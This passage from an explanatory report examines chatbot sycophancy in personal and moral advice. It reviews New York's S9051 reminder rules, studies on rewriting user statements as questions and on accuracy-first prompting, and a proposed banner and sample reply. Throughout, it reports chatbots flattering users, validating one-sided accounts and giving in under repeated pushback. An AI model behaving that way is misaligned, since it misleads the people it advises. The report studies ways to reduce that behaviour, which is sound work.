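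New York's three-hour reminders will not reach people who talk to chatbots only in short sessions. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and some became attached to it. Under New York's law, someone on that schedule would see the opening notice 20 times in four weeks but never a three-hour reminder. Someone who talked for seven hours without stopping would see the opening notice and two reminders.

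The European Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough in most cases, but that AI companions probably need periodic reminders because people may become emotionally dependent on them. It also warns of "banner blindness", where people get so used to notices that they stop seeing them. The Commission doesn't give a frequency that would balance these two concerns, and reminders may also hurt isolated users, so companies have little guidance on how often to show them.

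### Turning statements into questions

A notice leaves the user to correct for the flattery herself. Changing the replies could remove some of it before she reads them.

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, some for and some against, and varied how certain the speaker sounded. Three models replied to the statements, and two AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 15 for features such as flattery and excessive agreement.

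Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the speaker was "convinced" of something or wrote in the first person. Replies about relationships and hobbies were also more sycophantic than those about medical or mental health topics.

These results suggested that chatbots could reduce sycophancy by turning the user's statement into a question and answering that. In the one-step version, the same model rewrites the statement and replies. In the two-step version, one model rewrites the statement and passes only the question to another, which answers it. Dubois and colleagues compared both versions with a simple instruction to reply "without being sycophantic". The table converts their estimates into percentages, starting from a score that half of the unmodified replies would exceed.

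| Method | Change in log-odds | Replies exceeding that score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 50% |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | −0.62 | 35% |
| Turned into a question, one step | −0.97 | 27% |
| Turned into a question, two steps | −1.68 | 16% |

Some of this improvement is close to automatic, because a model can hardly agree too much with an opinion it hasn't been given. This isn't a flaw, since the method works by hiding the opinion, but a lower score doesn't show that the advice got better. An AI graded the replies and no people read them, so the percentages can't be compared with a banner's effect on what people believe. The tests also used single, artificial messages, while a real user might repeat her opinion in every message.

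Users could do some of this themselves by asking questions instead of stating opinions, as Dubois and colleagues suggest. Koyuturk and co-authors (2026) have tested training for users. This habit would be simple to teach, though it may be harder to remember during an argument with a friend.

### Telling the chatbot to put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain tried a fuller instruction, telling one version of their chatbot to judge claims on their merits, point out problems, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change.

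| Test of the replies | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view (one of three question sets) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Validated the user | 78.4% | 50.1% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Told both sides of a quarrel they weren't at fault | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 59.6% | 81.9% |

The instruction worked much better on some kinds of sycophancy than on others. It cut acceptance of the user's framing by about 60%, but the share of quarrels in which both sides were cleared fell by only about a fifth. Clearing both sides may sometimes be right, since two people can quarrel without either behaving badly. Still, a company that measured only how often its chatbot validated people could overestimate how much its moral advice had improved.

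The accuracy-first version did worse when Naveed and Fain tested their chatbots on people. In policy discussions with 200 people, it scored lower than the ordinary chatbot on five-point scales for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). Another 198 people used the chatbots to improve two emails. Those using the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for those using a mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. One of the emails was a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, so there may not have been much to improve.

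Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the chatbot's disagreement or the way it was expressed, because their instructions affected both. Sun and Wang (2025) varied friendliness and agreement separately and found that agreeing with users raised trust in a less friendly chatbot but lowered it in a friendly one, where it seemed less authentic. If that also holds for personal advice, a friendly chatbot might be able to stop agreeing with everyone without losing their trust. Friendliness also seems fairly safe in a single conversation, since a warmer tone didn't noticeably change how right Cheng and colleagues' participants felt they were.

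A company might still worry about losing users who prefer an affirming chatbot. A law like S9051 reduces that worry because it binds competitors too. There may also be little commercial reason to make chatbots more flattering than they already are, since neither of Naveed and Fain's deliberately sycophantic versions got significantly better ratings than the ordinary chatbot.

### Adding the other person's view

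Even a less sycophantic model has only the user's account of a quarrel. It could ask what that account leaves out or describe how the other person might see things.

The three-week study tested something close to this on people. Its neutral chatbot presented several perspectives, and users of that chatbot were more satisfied with their social lives than users of the affirming one. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from hearing other perspectives and how much from not hearing constant agreement.

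The evidence on asking questions is less direct. Chatbots that questioned people's political views made those views less extreme but came across as biased. A question such as "How did she find out?" might provoke less resistance because it asks for a fact rather than challenging an opinion, but the political experiments didn't test this.

### One banner and one reply, redesigned

Suppose the user who left her friend out of a weekend trip writes that she doesn't think she did anything wrong, because the car had four seats and the friend cancelled last time. She then asks whether she should apologise. In the original set-up, the banner labels the chatbot as an AI, and the chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong.

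A new banner could appear once she has described the quarrel, just above the reply:

> This AI has only your side of the story. When we gave it the same quarrels from both sides, in 1 case out of 4 it told both people they weren't at fault.

The banner tells her two things she may not have considered, and it replaces a vague "may" with a rate. The company would have to measure that rate for its own chatbot, since one in four is the result for GPT-5.4-mini. It would also need to show any identity notice the law requires at the start. No direct evidence supports this wording, because none of Ibrahim and colleagues' banners gave a rate. The banner could backfire if she decides that one in four is low and that the verdict she received is probably sound.

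The reply could be:

> Falling out with a friend over this sounds miserable. I can't tell whether you were in the wrong, because I don't know what she had been told about the trip. The car was full, but she may still have felt that everyone made plans behind her back. How did she find out? If she heard about it from someone else, you could apologise for that without saying you should have invited her.

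Turning statements into questions would help a little to produce this reply. "Should I apologise?" is already a question, so it would stay the same. Her claim that she did nothing wrong would become something like "Is it wrong to leave a friend out of a trip?" Dubois and colleagues' results suggest that the model would then be less likely to agree with her, but the rewording would give it no more information about the friend.

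The sympathetic first sentence is there because people rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful. For a 16-year-old user in New York, even this sentence might pose a legal problem from January, because S9051 restricts unprompted comments about a user's emotions.

Because the reply gives no verdict, she may read it as approval, as Cheng and colleagues' point about neutral replies suggests. The new reply therefore tells her what information is missing instead of just declining to judge. It is unknown whether this is enough to stop her from reading it as approval.

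The sentence about the friend's feelings has the best theoretical support. Affirming chatbots mention the other person less, and the mathematical models of sycophancy suggest that one-sided evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. But the chatbot is guessing at what the friend feels. She may have known about the trip for weeks and be upset about something else, so the chatbot asks how she found out before suggesting what to apologise for.

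The suggested apology has the weakest support. Participants who read disapproving replies were more likely to apologise in the messages they drafted, but this reply doesn't disapprove of anything. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot couldn't suggest an apology unless the user asked, so their experiment provides no evidence for it either. If the user did behave well, pressing her to apologise would be the opposite mistake, so the suggestion depends on her answer.

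Instead of answering the question, she might write back that her friend is always like this and that she did nothing wrong. Naveed and Fain's ordinary model often switched to agreeing under this kind of pressure, so a company testing the new design should check the chatbot's reply the third time she insists, as well as its first reply.
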